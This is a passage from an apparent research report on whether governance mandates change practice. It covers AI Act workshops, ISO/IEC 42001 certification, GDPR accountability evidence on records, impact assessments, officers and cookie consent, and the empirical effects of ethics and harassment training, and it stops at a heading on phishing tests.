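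Regulation helped responsible-AI staff win budgets and managers' attention, because they could cite the GDPR and the coming AI Act. Some companies set up policies and roles before any enforcement had begun. Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy officers described something similar. But responsible-AI staff also feared that a lack of time and money was turning their work into box-ticking. In studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone qualified to do it. Deng and colleagues, citing Edelman and Waldman, suggest that similar symbolic compliance may already be emerging in AI.

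Most of this evidence is testimony. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies included controlled experiments. Few studies concerned generative AI, and the review calls for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety frameworks the new American laws regulate. The studies are good evidence that companies have built structures and that their staff find them under-resourced, but they provide little evidence about whether the resulting systems harm fewer people.

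### Which duties developers thought worth the effort

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied how one development team worked out what the AI Act required of it. Jarvers was the AI governance officer of a start-up that makes training and support software for industrial workplaces and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products were not high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare. He and his co-author reduced the relevant articles to 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight colleagues spent 90 minutes working out how to meet them, then charted their proposals by expected effort and benefit.

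The developers rated human oversight, instructions for use and telling users that they are dealing with AI as valuable and mostly easy to implement. Logging took more work, but they also found it valuable because they already wanted to trace the errors that customers reported. The team installed a monitoring tool to meet the logging requirement and trace these errors. One engineer said that customers' descriptions had often been incomplete, but now "we can trace exactly what happened".

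Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management fell in the "Money Pit" corner of the chart, meaning high effort and low impact. The developers called the value of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about keeping it up to date. The Act provides for a simplified documentation form for small firms, but the form had not appeared eighteen months after enactment. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with a duty when they can see that it helps users or themselves, and are likely to treat it as box-ticking when it seems to serve only auditors.

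The favourable rating for oversight should be read cautiously because the team had already built human review into the product. Its first action to meet the oversight duty was to document the existing design with screenshots and diagrams. The duty had not yet changed how anyone oversaw the system, and nobody tested whether users caught the system's mistakes. Developers are also poor judges of how useful documentation is to outsiders, who may have no other way to find out how a system works.

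The study covered one willing company for eight weeks, and the researcher had a professional stake in the result. Some participants said afterwards that they no longer saw governance only as a burden, but seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and money. A workshop can help a team find the duties that coincide with its own interests, but it can do little about the other duties, where teams are most tempted to comply only on paper.

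### Could more governance mean less control?

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that regulation can reduce a firm's ability to control its AI systems. As rules multiply and the systems become more complex, the firm may add committees and policies that themselves weaken its control, whereas decoupling leaves control unchanged.

He gives four mechanisms. First, authority is split among the legal, compliance, security and ethics departments. Second, firms add symbolic structures, such as advisory committees that cannot veto anything. Third, control passes to outside vendors, who can change a model without the firm seeing how. Fourth, authority becomes paralysed. At the insurer, a claims manager who notices that the system has begun refusing valid claims might need approval from four departments and an answer from the supplier before she can switch it off, whereas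 before the reforms she could have done it that afternoon.

Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis, offering propositions for others to test and saying that inversion need not occur everywhere. Complexity is a rival explanation, because systems that are hard to control also attract more rules, and a firm might have had even less control without them. The responsible-AI studies also contain some evidence against his hypothesis, since regulation sometimes gave staff the money and standing to intervene. Researchers could test it by running drills in firms with few and many layers of approval and timing how long each firm takes to stop a faulty system.

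### What a certificate covers

Firms can also buy an interpretation of the law. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a system in place. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos compare the standard to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, which does not specify what any particular product must do. The AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for each high-risk AI system, including what it must log and what its users must be told.

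Their start-up held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but one action agreed at the workshop was to communicate the certified risk management process to the development team, which suggests that developers knew little about it. The company's information security certificate, ISO 27001, seems to have reflected daily work more closely, since the team found that its existing security measures already met much of what the Act requires. A certificate can accompany real practice, but a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether it does.

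ISO/IEC 42001 is also not a harmonised European standard. When a firm follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Committees that include many industry experts write these standards, so the presumption openly brings the last stage of Edelman's process into the law. This is less worrying than silent deference by judges, because the Commission has to accept each standard first and critics can read it.

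Literacy courses have no such filter. The Commission's guidance does not require a certificate, but certificates are easy to sell because they give worried managers something to file. IAPP, the privacy association, sells an examination for AI governance professionals. The people who advise firms on what competence means may also earn money from certifying it, though this does not make the examination bad.

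A vendor earns most by selling the same course to everyone, because it spends most of its money on making the course and very little on each extra learner. The software records completion automatically. Deng and colleagues recommend recurring training that differs by role, and they describe practitioners who learned from mentors and colleagues on the job. A new handler may learn more from going through ten wrong refusals with an experienced one than from the course, but unless someone writes the session down, the insurer has no record of it to show an inspector.

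### When documents cost almost nothing

Writing a policy used to take time even if nobody read it, so a firm unwilling to spend that time had no policy to show. With a language model, the same firm can produce a policy, a risk assessment and a training plan in an afternoon, all tailored to its name and products. Open non-compliance then becomes ceremonial compliance, and inspectors lose the failure that was easiest to detect, a missing document. Developers have the most reason to automate the duties they find burdensome and pointless, such as technical documentation.

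Some automation makes records better. Software that updates a technical description whenever the code changes could relieve the burden that the start-up's developers complained about, and the description would still be based on the actual system. But a model can write a policy from a prompt without any information about how people work, and it will describe a careful review process whether or not one exists.

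In Australia, such text reached a published government report. A government department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that applies automatic penalties to welfare recipients. After the department published the report in 2025, a university researcher noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a language model, and repaid part of the fee. The department said the findings and recommendations still stood.

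The errors were discovered because an outsider could look up the references. Most compliance documents have no references. If the insurer's policy says that handlers open every original file before refusing a claim, an outsider can't look up whether they do.

This also complicates Deng and colleagues' proposal that regulators rely less on rigid templates and make organisations justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. A language model can write a persuasive justification as easily as it can fill in a template, though a postponed launch or a product change that customers can see is harder to fabricate.

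## What GDPR accountability changed and what it left on paper

Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has made organisations justify many of their decisions in writing. Researchers and regulators have had eight years to compare those documents with how organisations handle people's data. They have found plenty of compliance that exists only on paper, but also some changes in practice, a few of which lasted.

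### A duty to comply and to prove it

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out principles for using personal data, such as collecting no more than a purpose requires and keeping it no longer than necessary. Article 5(2) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to comply with these principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. The GDPR calls this accountability. Article 24 adds that the controller must take measures suited to the risk and update them where necessary.

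Accountability under the GDPR requires organisations to follow the data protection rules and to document that they do. Suppose an insurer needs claimants' medical reports for three years but keeps them for twenty. It is in breach even if its written policy promises deletion after three years. An insurer that deletes every report on time also falls short if it cannot show an inspector that it does.

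The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the controller. After hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2023 that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. It also ruled that national courts must examine the substance of such measures. This leaves European judges less room to do what the American judges in Edelman's sample often did, which was to credit an employer's policy without asking whether it worked.

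Four instruments do most of the work:

| Instrument | What goes in | Decision it should alter |
|---|---|---|
| Record of processing (Article 30) | Purposes, kinds of people and data, recipients and, where possible, deletion dates and security measures | What to delete and what to stop sharing |
| Data protection impact assessment (Article 35) | The planned use, its necessity and proportionality, the risks to people, and safeguards | Whether to go ahead, and with what design |
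| Data protection officer (Articles 37–39) | An expert's independent advice and monitoring | Any decision about personal data, while it can still change |
| Provable consent (Article 7) | Evidence that a person agreed, and to what | Whether to use that person's data at all |

### Records, and requests that test them

A record of processing is an inventory. An insurer's entry for claims handling might list names, bank details and medical reports, the software supplier that receives them and the date for deleting them. Whoever compiles it may discover that the marketing team has a copy of the medical reports, which it doesn't need. Compiling the record changes practice if that person gets the copy deleted, but not if they just add "marketing" to the list of recipients, which makes the record accurate without helping the claimants.

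The law treats keeping records of data use separately from the use itself. In a 2023 German asylum case, the Court of Justice ruled that failing to keep a record does not by itself make the use of the data unlawful.

Little research has measured whether compiling a record changes what data an organisation keeps. Access requests offer an indirect test. Anyone can ask a controller for a copy of their personal data, and the controller normally has a month to reply. An organisation that knows where its data is should be able to find what it holds on that person.

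For *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann sent requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, vendors fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, and between 19% and 26% of vendors were unreachable or never answered. Some replies contained misleading statements. The success rate fell between the start of the GDPR and the last round, perhaps because vendors had prepared for the deadline and then let their procedures lapse. Vendors that had a procedure and didn't use it show a policy–practice gap, but many of the silent vendors may never have had a procedure. App vendors are often small, so these rates may not apply to banks or insurers.

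Answering access requests promptly can also do harm. For *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur asked more than 150 organisations for the personal data of his fiancée and co-author, Casey Knerr, with her permission. Of the 83 that held data on her, 24% sent it without verifying who was asking. A compliance department that counts answered requests would log each of these as a success. This is a means–ends gap, because the organisations followed the access procedure but disclosed the data that the GDPR is supposed to protect.

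### Impact assessments that came late, and one that worked

A controller must carry out an impact assessment before using data in any way that is likely to create a high risk for people. If the risk remains high despite the planned safeguards, the controller must also consult the data protection authority before starting.

The timing of the assessment matters because changes get more expensive later. Before the insurer buys its claims system, an assessor can ask whether the system needs full medical reports or whether invoices would be enough. Once the supplier has connected the system to the medical archive, the insurer might have to pay for a second contract to change it, so everyone involved has a reason to find the risk acceptable.

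In England, the NHS Test and Trace programme began collecting data about people with coronavirus and their contacts in May 2020. In July, after the campaign group Open Rights Group threatened to sue, the government conceded that it had not completed an assessment covering the whole programme. It took a legal threat to establish this open non-compliance, even though the project was very prominent.

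A school in Skellefteå, Sweden, wrote a risk assessment before it tried using facial recognition to register the attendance of 22 pupils. Sweden's data protection authority found in 2019 that the assessment had not properly weighed the risks to the pupils or asked whether the method was proportionate to the purpose, and it fined the municipality 200,000 kronor. The missing analysis might have stopped the project, but checking only that the document existed would not have revealed this gap between policy and practice.

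Existing research can't tell us how typical such cases are, or even roughly what share of assessments change a design. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), a review by Iwaya and colleagues, found 45 studies of how organisations use these assessments, but only four were quantitative. The results contradicted one another, and many of the qualitative studies had weak methods.

GDPR accountability has produced at least one clear success. In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry had a consultancy, Privacy Company, assess the version of Microsoft Office that civil servants used. The consultants examined the data the software sent out and found that Microsoft was collecting information on a large scale about how individuals used it, without properly telling them. After negotiating with the government, Microsoft changed the product and its contract terms. A follow-up assessment in 2019 found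 no remaining high risks in the updated desktop version, provided that administrators chose the recommended settings.

This assessment was late under Article 35, since civil servants had already used Office for years. It worked anyway, probably because the consultants tested the software instead of asking the supplier to describe it, and because the customer was a national government buying for a very large workforce. A 500-person insurer that wrote an equally good assessment might not get its supplier to change anything.

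### What 17,490 replies showed about data protection officers

Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, as must organisations whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the controller and monitors its compliance. The controller must provide resources and involve the officer in good time in every issue concerning personal data. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.

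In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated how well this works. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together, reported the results in its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024). The authorities sent questionnaires to 61,962 recipients and received 17,490 replies, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers. The figures below are medians or averages of national results, so a country with a few dozen replies counts as much as one with thousands.

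Officers were short of money and time mainly in the public sector. Where authorities questioned private organisations, an average of 91% described their officer's resources as sufficient, compared with 66% where they questioned public bodies. Public-sector officers were also less likely to have a deputy or a budget. Overall, only about 46% of officers worked full-time in the role.

Even an officer with enough time can only advise on what they hear about. A median of 23% of respondents said that the organisation involved or consulted its officer every time it dealt with a data protection issue, and 42% said that the officer always had enough information. An organisation that has an officer but leaves them out of decisions has a policy–practice gap. On how well the organisation followed the officer's opinions, 54% answered "very well" and 36% "good". Only 35% said that the organisation always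 documented its reasons when it rejected the officer's advice.

A median of 14% of respondents reported that officers received instructions on how to do their job, which the GDPR forbids. In four countries, at least 30% said that nobody expected the officer to report to top management. At most 4.35% of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or penalised. That could mean that the legal protection works, or that officers seldom challenge their organisations enough to need it.

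Conflicts of interest were common. In about a third of replies, the officer drafted and carried out impact assessments, although this is the controller's job and the officer is supposed to give independent advice on the result. In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said that the officer belonged to the highest level of management. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2023 that a conflict may exist if the officer also helps to decide why and how the organisation uses personal data. If the insurer's head of claims were its officer, she would be reviewing her own decision to buy the claims system. Even if she did this conscientiously, there would be a means–ends gap, because the file would contain a review but nobody independent would have checked the decision.

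Self-reporting probably inflated these results. The EDPB noted that answers about compliance were more favourable in formal investigations than in large anonymous surveys. On average, 61% of organisations said they followed their officer's opinions very well, while 47% of officers said this of their organisation. The two groups came largely from different countries, so candour may explain only part of the difference. Only 12 respondents admitted to having no officer when the law required one, and the EDPB thought this highly unlikely to be the full extent of the problem.

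Still, the officers have had some practical effect. Before the GDPR, many EU countries did not require organisations to have an officer, and by 2023 more than 700,000 organisations had registered one. Ten of the participating authorities judged the results positive or satisfactory overall, while four considered awareness and compliance low or insufficient. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, concluded in its *Coordinated Enforcement Action on the role of data protection officers* (2024) that officers there generally have "a tangible impact". These institutions had to appoint officers long before the GDPR, which gave the role more time to gain authority. Like the privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed, their officers show that the role can influence what an organisation does.

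The Vienna non-profit noyb, which brings privacy complaints, gave a more pessimistic assessment in *GDPR: a culture of non-compliance?* (2024). It surveyed more than 1,000 data protection professionals, and 74% said that an inspector who walked into an average company would find relevant violations. The respondents were describing other companies as well as their own, so they had less reason to be flattering. But people who answer a survey by a campaigning organisation may also be unusually critical, and one violation in a large company is weak evidence about the rest of its conduct. The two surveys are compatible, because an organisation can follow its officer's advice closely on the issues it raises with the officer and break the law on others.

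### Proof of a consent that nobody gave

European law requires websites to get consent before they store or read cookies that the service doesn't strictly need, including those advertisers use to track people across sites. The GDPR sets the standard for valid consent and requires controllers to be able to prove they obtained it. Most sites ask for consent with a banner, and many buy the banner from a consent management platform, a company whose software displays it and stores the user's answer.

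In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues searched the UK's 10,000 most visited websites for consent banners from the five most popular platforms and found 680. Only 11.8% met all three of the minimum conditions they tested: the user had to take a clear action to consent, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

The researchers also showed 40 volunteers different consent banners as they browsed. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The platform logs a click on "accept" the same way under either design, so the log can prove that a person clicked but doesn't show whether they had a fair choice.

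*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) compared the consent that websites stored with what users had chosen. Many banners follow an advertising industry standard under which the site stores the user's answer in a form that advertising companies can read, so a program can make this comparison. On 141 of 1,426 sites, the banner registered consent before the user had chosen anything. Closer tests on 560 sites found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them, and 27 stored a "yes" after the user had refused. An advertiser who relied on these false records would have had documentation of consent that users had not given.

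The largest repeat measurement, *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), by Bouhoula and colleagues, covered 97,000 websites popular in the EU, regardless of their banner software. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse cookies, 65.4% probably kept collecting data after the user refused. This figure is uncertain because software inferred each cookie's purpose, and it makes mistakes. The three studies used different samples and tests, so they don't establish a trend, but they do show that the problem persisted six years after the GDPR took effect.

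A site that lets visitors refuse consent and then ignores their refusal has a policy–practice gap. Better enforcement could close that gap but still leave a means–ends gap. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues varied the consent banner shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website and found that people were more likely to respond when it appeared at the lower left of the screen. If a banner's position affects whether people make a choice at all, a valid click is weak evidence that they thought about their data.

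Cookie banners did change when an authority checked particular sites. In November 2023 the UK's data protection authority, which enforces a British version of the GDPR, warned 53 of the country's 100 most visited websites about their banners. By the end of January 2024, 38 had changed them to comply. In January 2022 the French authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. That spring, Google added a button in Europe to reject all cookies.

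### Why outsiders could count banners but not assessments

Websites show their cookie banners to everyone, so researchers can study them without asking the companies for anything. A program can visit thousands of sites, click "refuse" and list the cookies that arrive anyway, and other researchers can repeat the visits a year later. The legal test is also fairly definite. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, and software can detect such boxes.

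The GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish their impact assessments. A researcher who collected a hundred would probably be relying on organisations willing to share them, which are likely to be better than average. The researcher would also need to know the projects well enough to notice which risks the assessments had missed. Judging the timing would require knowing when each organisation made its decision, which may have been months before the date on the document.

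An assessment's best outcomes are hard to observe. If one persuades the insurer not to collect medical reports, there is no product to inspect or complaint to investigate. A bad assessment may come to light through an authority or a court case, as the Swedish and English ones did. Published evidence about assessments therefore probably overrepresents failures, while surveys in which organisations report on themselves have the opposite bias.

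Access requests fall in between. Anyone can send one, but a program can't easily send 97,000, and people who get a reply rarely know what the company left out.

The banner studies justify a harsh judgement about banners, but they provide little information about the GDPR's effect on hospitals' patient records or employers' personnel files, which crawlers cannot reach.

### What happened to tracking and stored data

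Websites changed their privacy paperwork quickly around the GDPR's May 2018 deadline. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2019) followed 6,579 popular websites across the EU and found that 72.6% of those with a privacy policy updated it close to the deadline. By then 62.1% displayed a cookie notice, up 16 percentage points since January.

Tracking on news websites also fell. *Changes in Third-Party Content on European News Websites after GDPR* (Libert, Graves and Nielsen, 2018) compared sites in seven European countries before and after the deadline and found that the number of cookies from outside companies fell by 22% per page between April and July 2018. News sites carry a lot of advertising, so the result may not hold for other sites, and comparing two dates cannot rule out other causes.

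Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration*. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of outside technology companies fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but use of advertising companies, the category that regulators examined most closely, remained lower. Sites may have cut back because they expected enforcement and relaxed when little came, though a correlation across categories can't establish that. Sites were also more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so the market temporarily became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining relative to their rivals.

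Consent requirements let some people avoid tracking entirely. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) used data from a company that tracks visitors to travel websites and found that the company observed 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR. This was a real change for those who opted out, but the company could follow the remaining consumers for longer. The reason may be that people who used to delete their cookies, and so kept reappearing as new visitors, now refused cookies instead.

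The best evidence of lasting change concerns data storage. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) compares European and American customers of a large cloud computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing. A firm that only wanted to look compliant could have written a deletion policy and kept the data, so these reductions show a change in practice. The study measures only quantities, so it can't show whether firms got rid of sensitive records or old server logs, and firms that store less may also be losing useful data.

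Of these effects, the fall in data storage and the decline in the use of advertising companies are the strongest candidates for substantive change, meaning that firms changed their conduct as the law intended and did not soon change it back. None of the studies can isolate how much records, assessments or officers contributed. The law also raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and firms may have deleted data only because they feared fines. Fines turned out to be rare, with national authorities imposing them in about 1.3% of their cases on average, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025).

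### The proposals to trim the records

The EU is now cutting back some of the paperwork. Under the current Article 30, an organisation with fewer than 250 staff must keep a record of its data processing only if the processing is likely to create a risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data. Almost every employer processes data regularly to run its payroll, so the exemption helps very few.

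In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt organisations with fewer than 750 staff from keeping records of their data processing, unless that processing was likely to result in a high risk. ICTRecht, a legal consultancy, explains in *EC introduces reduction of GDPR obligations for small businesses* that under this wording a small firm would no longer have to keep records just because it processed data regularly. In the EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR*, the authorities supported lighter record-keeping but asked why the Commission had chosen 750 instead of the 500 it first considered. They also said the records were useful for meeting other duties, including those concerning people's rights over their data.

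Negotiators raised the limit further, agreeing to exempt companies that employ fewer than 1,000 people and have either turnover under €200 million or assets under €172 million, according to Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise on 26 June 2026. Parliament adopted the package in late November, but the Council still has to adopt it formally, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The old rule therefore still applied at the start of December 2026.

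Isabelle Roccia, who heads the European branch of the privacy association IAPP, expects "barely anything" to change. She points out in *A view from Brussels* that companies must still work out whether their processing is high-risk and carry out impact assessments where it is. Companies that need a data protection officer must generally keep their records too, except for low-risk processing that is incidental to their main business. An insurer with only 500 staff would probably still have to keep a record of its medical claims processing if it handles those claims on a large scale.

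People who do this work might have cut other paperwork. In July 2025 noyb surveyed 510 data protection officers, recruited through its own newsletter and social media accounts. PPC Land's headline, *GDPR pros want less paperwork, not fewer rights*, sums up the result. In *Evidence-Based GDPR Optimisation* (2026), noyb says the most paperwork often comes from dealings between controllers and processors, the companies that handle data for controllers. The new exemption leaves those dealings largely unchanged.

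A second package, the Digital Omnibus, would amend more of the GDPR, as well as the rules on online tracking. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

An exempt company will still have to answer access requests and delete data it no longer needs. If its staff use the record to find that data, dropping the record will save little, because they will need another list. The exemption will save the most for companies that kept the record only to show an inspector.

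## Whether mandated ethics and security training changes conduct

American companies were training staff in ethics, harassment law and computer security long before anyone passed an AI rule. They had a legal reason, since a training programme could reduce a fine or help defeat a lawsuit. Researchers have since checked whether this training changes how employees behave. Investment advisers who had to learn more ethics for their qualifying exam later committed less misconduct, but at one large company, employees who were shown a training page became easier to deceive.

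### What a programme is worth in court

Since 1991, federal judges have sentenced convicted companies under guidelines that lower the fine if the company had an effective compliance and ethics programme. The judge sets a base fine for the offence, then multiplies it by an amount that depends on the company's culpability score. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2024) subtracts three points from that score for an effective programme. For a company with a base fine of $10 million and a score of five, this would lower the range of possible fines from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

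In 2004 the Commission tightened the criteria with an amendment, *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight*, which required a programme to include training to qualify. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) reports that 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 received the reduction. Of all those sentenced, 89.6% had no programme, and the Commission suggests that lacking an effective one may contribute to prosecution. The figures are consistent with programmes preventing crimes, but also with companies that have programmes avoiding trial, because prosecutors consider a company's programme when they decide whether to charge it.

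Harassment law created a similar incentive. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some claims over harassment by supervisors. An employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures. Lawyers took this as a reason to train everyone. Yet by then 74% of companies already had harassment training and 95% had grievance procedures, according to *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019). The Court had endorsed what personnel departments were already doing, much as the lower courts did in Edelman's account.

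Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that giving companies legal leniency for their compliance programmes was likely to fail. A court can see that a company has a code of conduct, a hotline and a course, but it has little information about whether they work, so the company gains most from the cheapest programme that looks effective. American law offered such leniency in fields from environmental law to health care, and Krawiec found little evidence that internal compliance structures reduced misconduct in any of them. What she calls cosmetic compliance is ceremonial compliance that also earns the company leniency. Her argument gives reason to expect many such programmes, though some companies will build good ones anyway.

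In a 1990s survey of the largest American industrial and service companies, 98% of the 254 that responded had some kind of ethics code or policy, but most were only "going through the motions", according to Newswise's *How serious is big business about ethics*. *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999), by the same researchers, found that outside pressure encouraged programmes that were easy to detach from a company's work, while commitment from top managers encouraged both these and programmes that became part of the work. A company can publish a code of conduct without changing anyone's job, for instance, but it can't easily ignore the code if managers have to consider it in every promotion. A legal mandate is outside pressure, so this evidence suggests it will mostly produce the parts of a programme that a company can keep separate from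 its work.

### Knowledge, attitudes and conduct

Training can change what people know, think and do. A completion record shows only that someone complied with the training policy, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out.

Knowledge is the easiest of the three to improve. In laboratory experiments cited by Dobbin and Kalev, harassment training made people better at recognising harassment and taught them how to complain. Security courses also raise quiz scores, but not for long. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) cites studies in which the gains disappeared within four to five months, and one in which they lasted only a month.

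Training can make attitudes worse. In some experiments, men who rated themselves more likely to harass someone often rated themselves even higher after the training. In another, men who took the training became less likely to see coercing a subordinate as sexual harassment and more likely to blame the victim, while women did not react this way. Trainees could therefore have passed a test on the company's policy while becoming more hostile to it.

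Weaver and Treviño (1999), in *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, found more encouraging results at a large financial services company, where employees who thought the ethics programme was about affirming shared values also reported better results on seven outcomes concerning attitudes and behaviour. But the same employees rated the programme and reported the outcomes, so those who liked their employer might have answered everything favourably.

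Harassment law is concerned with conduct, which is very hard to measure. Surveys of American federal workers asked women about six specific forms of harassment. In 1980, when training was almost unknown, 42% said they had experienced at least one in the previous two years. By 1987 three-quarters of federal workers had completed training, and the figure was still 42%. In 1994 it was 44%. Training may have made women more likely to recognise harassment, which would hide a real decline, although asking about specific acts should limit that problem.

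In 2016 a task force of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, reviewed three decades of harassment training. The *Report of the Co-Chairs of the EEOC Select Task Force* (Feldblum and Lipnic, 2016) concluded that much of it had failed to prevent harassment because it focused on avoiding legal liability. The task force thought there was too little research to say whether training prevents harassment on its own. Business Management Daily's *EEOC weighs in* overstated the verdict on prevention and training when it summed it up as "For the most part, they don't work". The task force wanted employers to train people differently. *Taking Workplace Training to the Next Level* (O'Neill, Cobey and Dragoo) notes that most of its recommendations concerned training and related efforts, and that it favoured live, interactive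 sessions.

### Training managers and training everyone

Harassment is hard to count, so Dobbin and Kalev studied the share of managers who were women, which employers have to report. Women often leave their jobs after being harassed, so a programme that reduces harassment should raise that share. Dobbin and Kalev asked 805 private employers when they had introduced each programme, then matched the answers to the workforce figures that employers file with the EEOC every year, using data from 1971 to 2002. For each employer, they estimated how the share of women managers changed after a programme began, allowing for the employer's other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

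After companies started training their managers, the share of white, black and Asian-American women in management rose. White women gained most in workplaces that started with few women managers, where their share rose by an estimated 16% (for example, from 5% of managers to 5.8%). Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women gained 14% to 16%, but only where women already held more than 37.5% of management jobs. After companies started training all employees, no group of women gained, and the share of white women in management fell in the workplaces with the most women managers. New grievance procedures also did harm, mainly to minority women in companies where nearly all managers were men.

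Dobbin and Kalev attribute the difference to what the two courses usually taught. Managers learned to spot signs of trouble, step in and help the person affected, so the course treated them as allies of the victims. Ordinary employees usually got a list of forbidden acts and their penalties, which many men took as an accusation. The researchers also found that diversity training for managers did not have the same effect, which suggests that the managers' course did not work merely by signalling that the company favoured equality.

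Managers also have more authority than other employees to act on their training. A manager who notices harassment can move the harasser or start an investigation, while a junior employee can do much less. The study can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the authority, because companies rarely gave the managers' course to everyone. Dobbin and Kalev suggest that they do so. Evidence from the US Army gives this idea some support. Soldiers who took a course on intervening as bystanders were more likely, four months later, to say that they had stepped in to stop a sexual assault or stalking. But these were self-reports, and soldiers may be more used to intervening than office workers.

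The share of women in management is also an indirect measure. A company that trains its managers may have just become serious about keeping women, and the researchers could control only for the policies they had asked about. The data also end before online courses became common, so they can't show whether a video watched alone does better than a classroom session, though that seems unlikely.

Diversity training has a weaker record. In a 2006 study of 708 private workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared changes in the share of women and black men in management after workplaces adopted different kinds of diversity programme. Training and diversity evaluations meant to reduce managers' bias had the least effect. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when a company made somebody responsible for the result, through an affirmative action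 plan, a diversity committee or a full-time post. Training also worked better in these companies.

### Lawbreaking and the advisers' exam

In 2002, Marie McKendall and colleagues compared large companies' ethics programmes with their records of violating federal workplace safety rules, and found no sign that the programmes reduced violations. Companies may build programmes in response to trouble, which would hide a benefit. An ethics course about bribery and gifts is also unlikely to improve workplace safety. Still, the comparison did not support the sentencing guidelines' assumption that such programmes help to prevent crime.

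The best evidence that ethics training can work comes from financial advisers. Many Americans take an exam to qualify as investment advisers. State securities regulators design it and the industry's own regulator administers it, according to MIT Sloan. In 2010 the exam began to cover less about rules and ethics and more technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) used this change to compare people who had prepared for the two versions. The study started from records of nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019).

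The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and in the same year. For example, two colleagues at one branch in 2015 might have passed in 2009 and 2011. They would have had the same manager, the same sales targets and similar customers, but one would have had to study more ethics. Comparing everyone who passed before 2010 with everyone who passed later would have been misleading, because the earlier group might have worked at stricter firms or in towns with fewer elderly customers to cheat. The researchers also accounted for qualifications and experience, since advisers who passed earlier have usually worked longer.

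Advisers who had passed the older exam, which had more ethics in it, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct, which included fraud and theft. As an illustration, if 8 in every 1,000 advisers committed misconduct after taking the new exam, about 6 in every 1,000 would have done so after the old one. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the exam affected what advisers considered acceptable, beyond teaching them specific rules. Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave a firm during a scandal, which someone who had only memorised rules would have less reason to do.

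The study counts only misconduct that appears on an adviser's record, and people who entered finance before and after 2010 may have differed in unrecorded ways. The comparison is still much stronger evidence than a survey, because the advisers did not choose how much ethics the exam contained. Both groups took an exam, so the result shows the value of including more ethics in a serious exam, but it does not show that just any ethics course is better than none.

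### Fake phishing emails as a test of training

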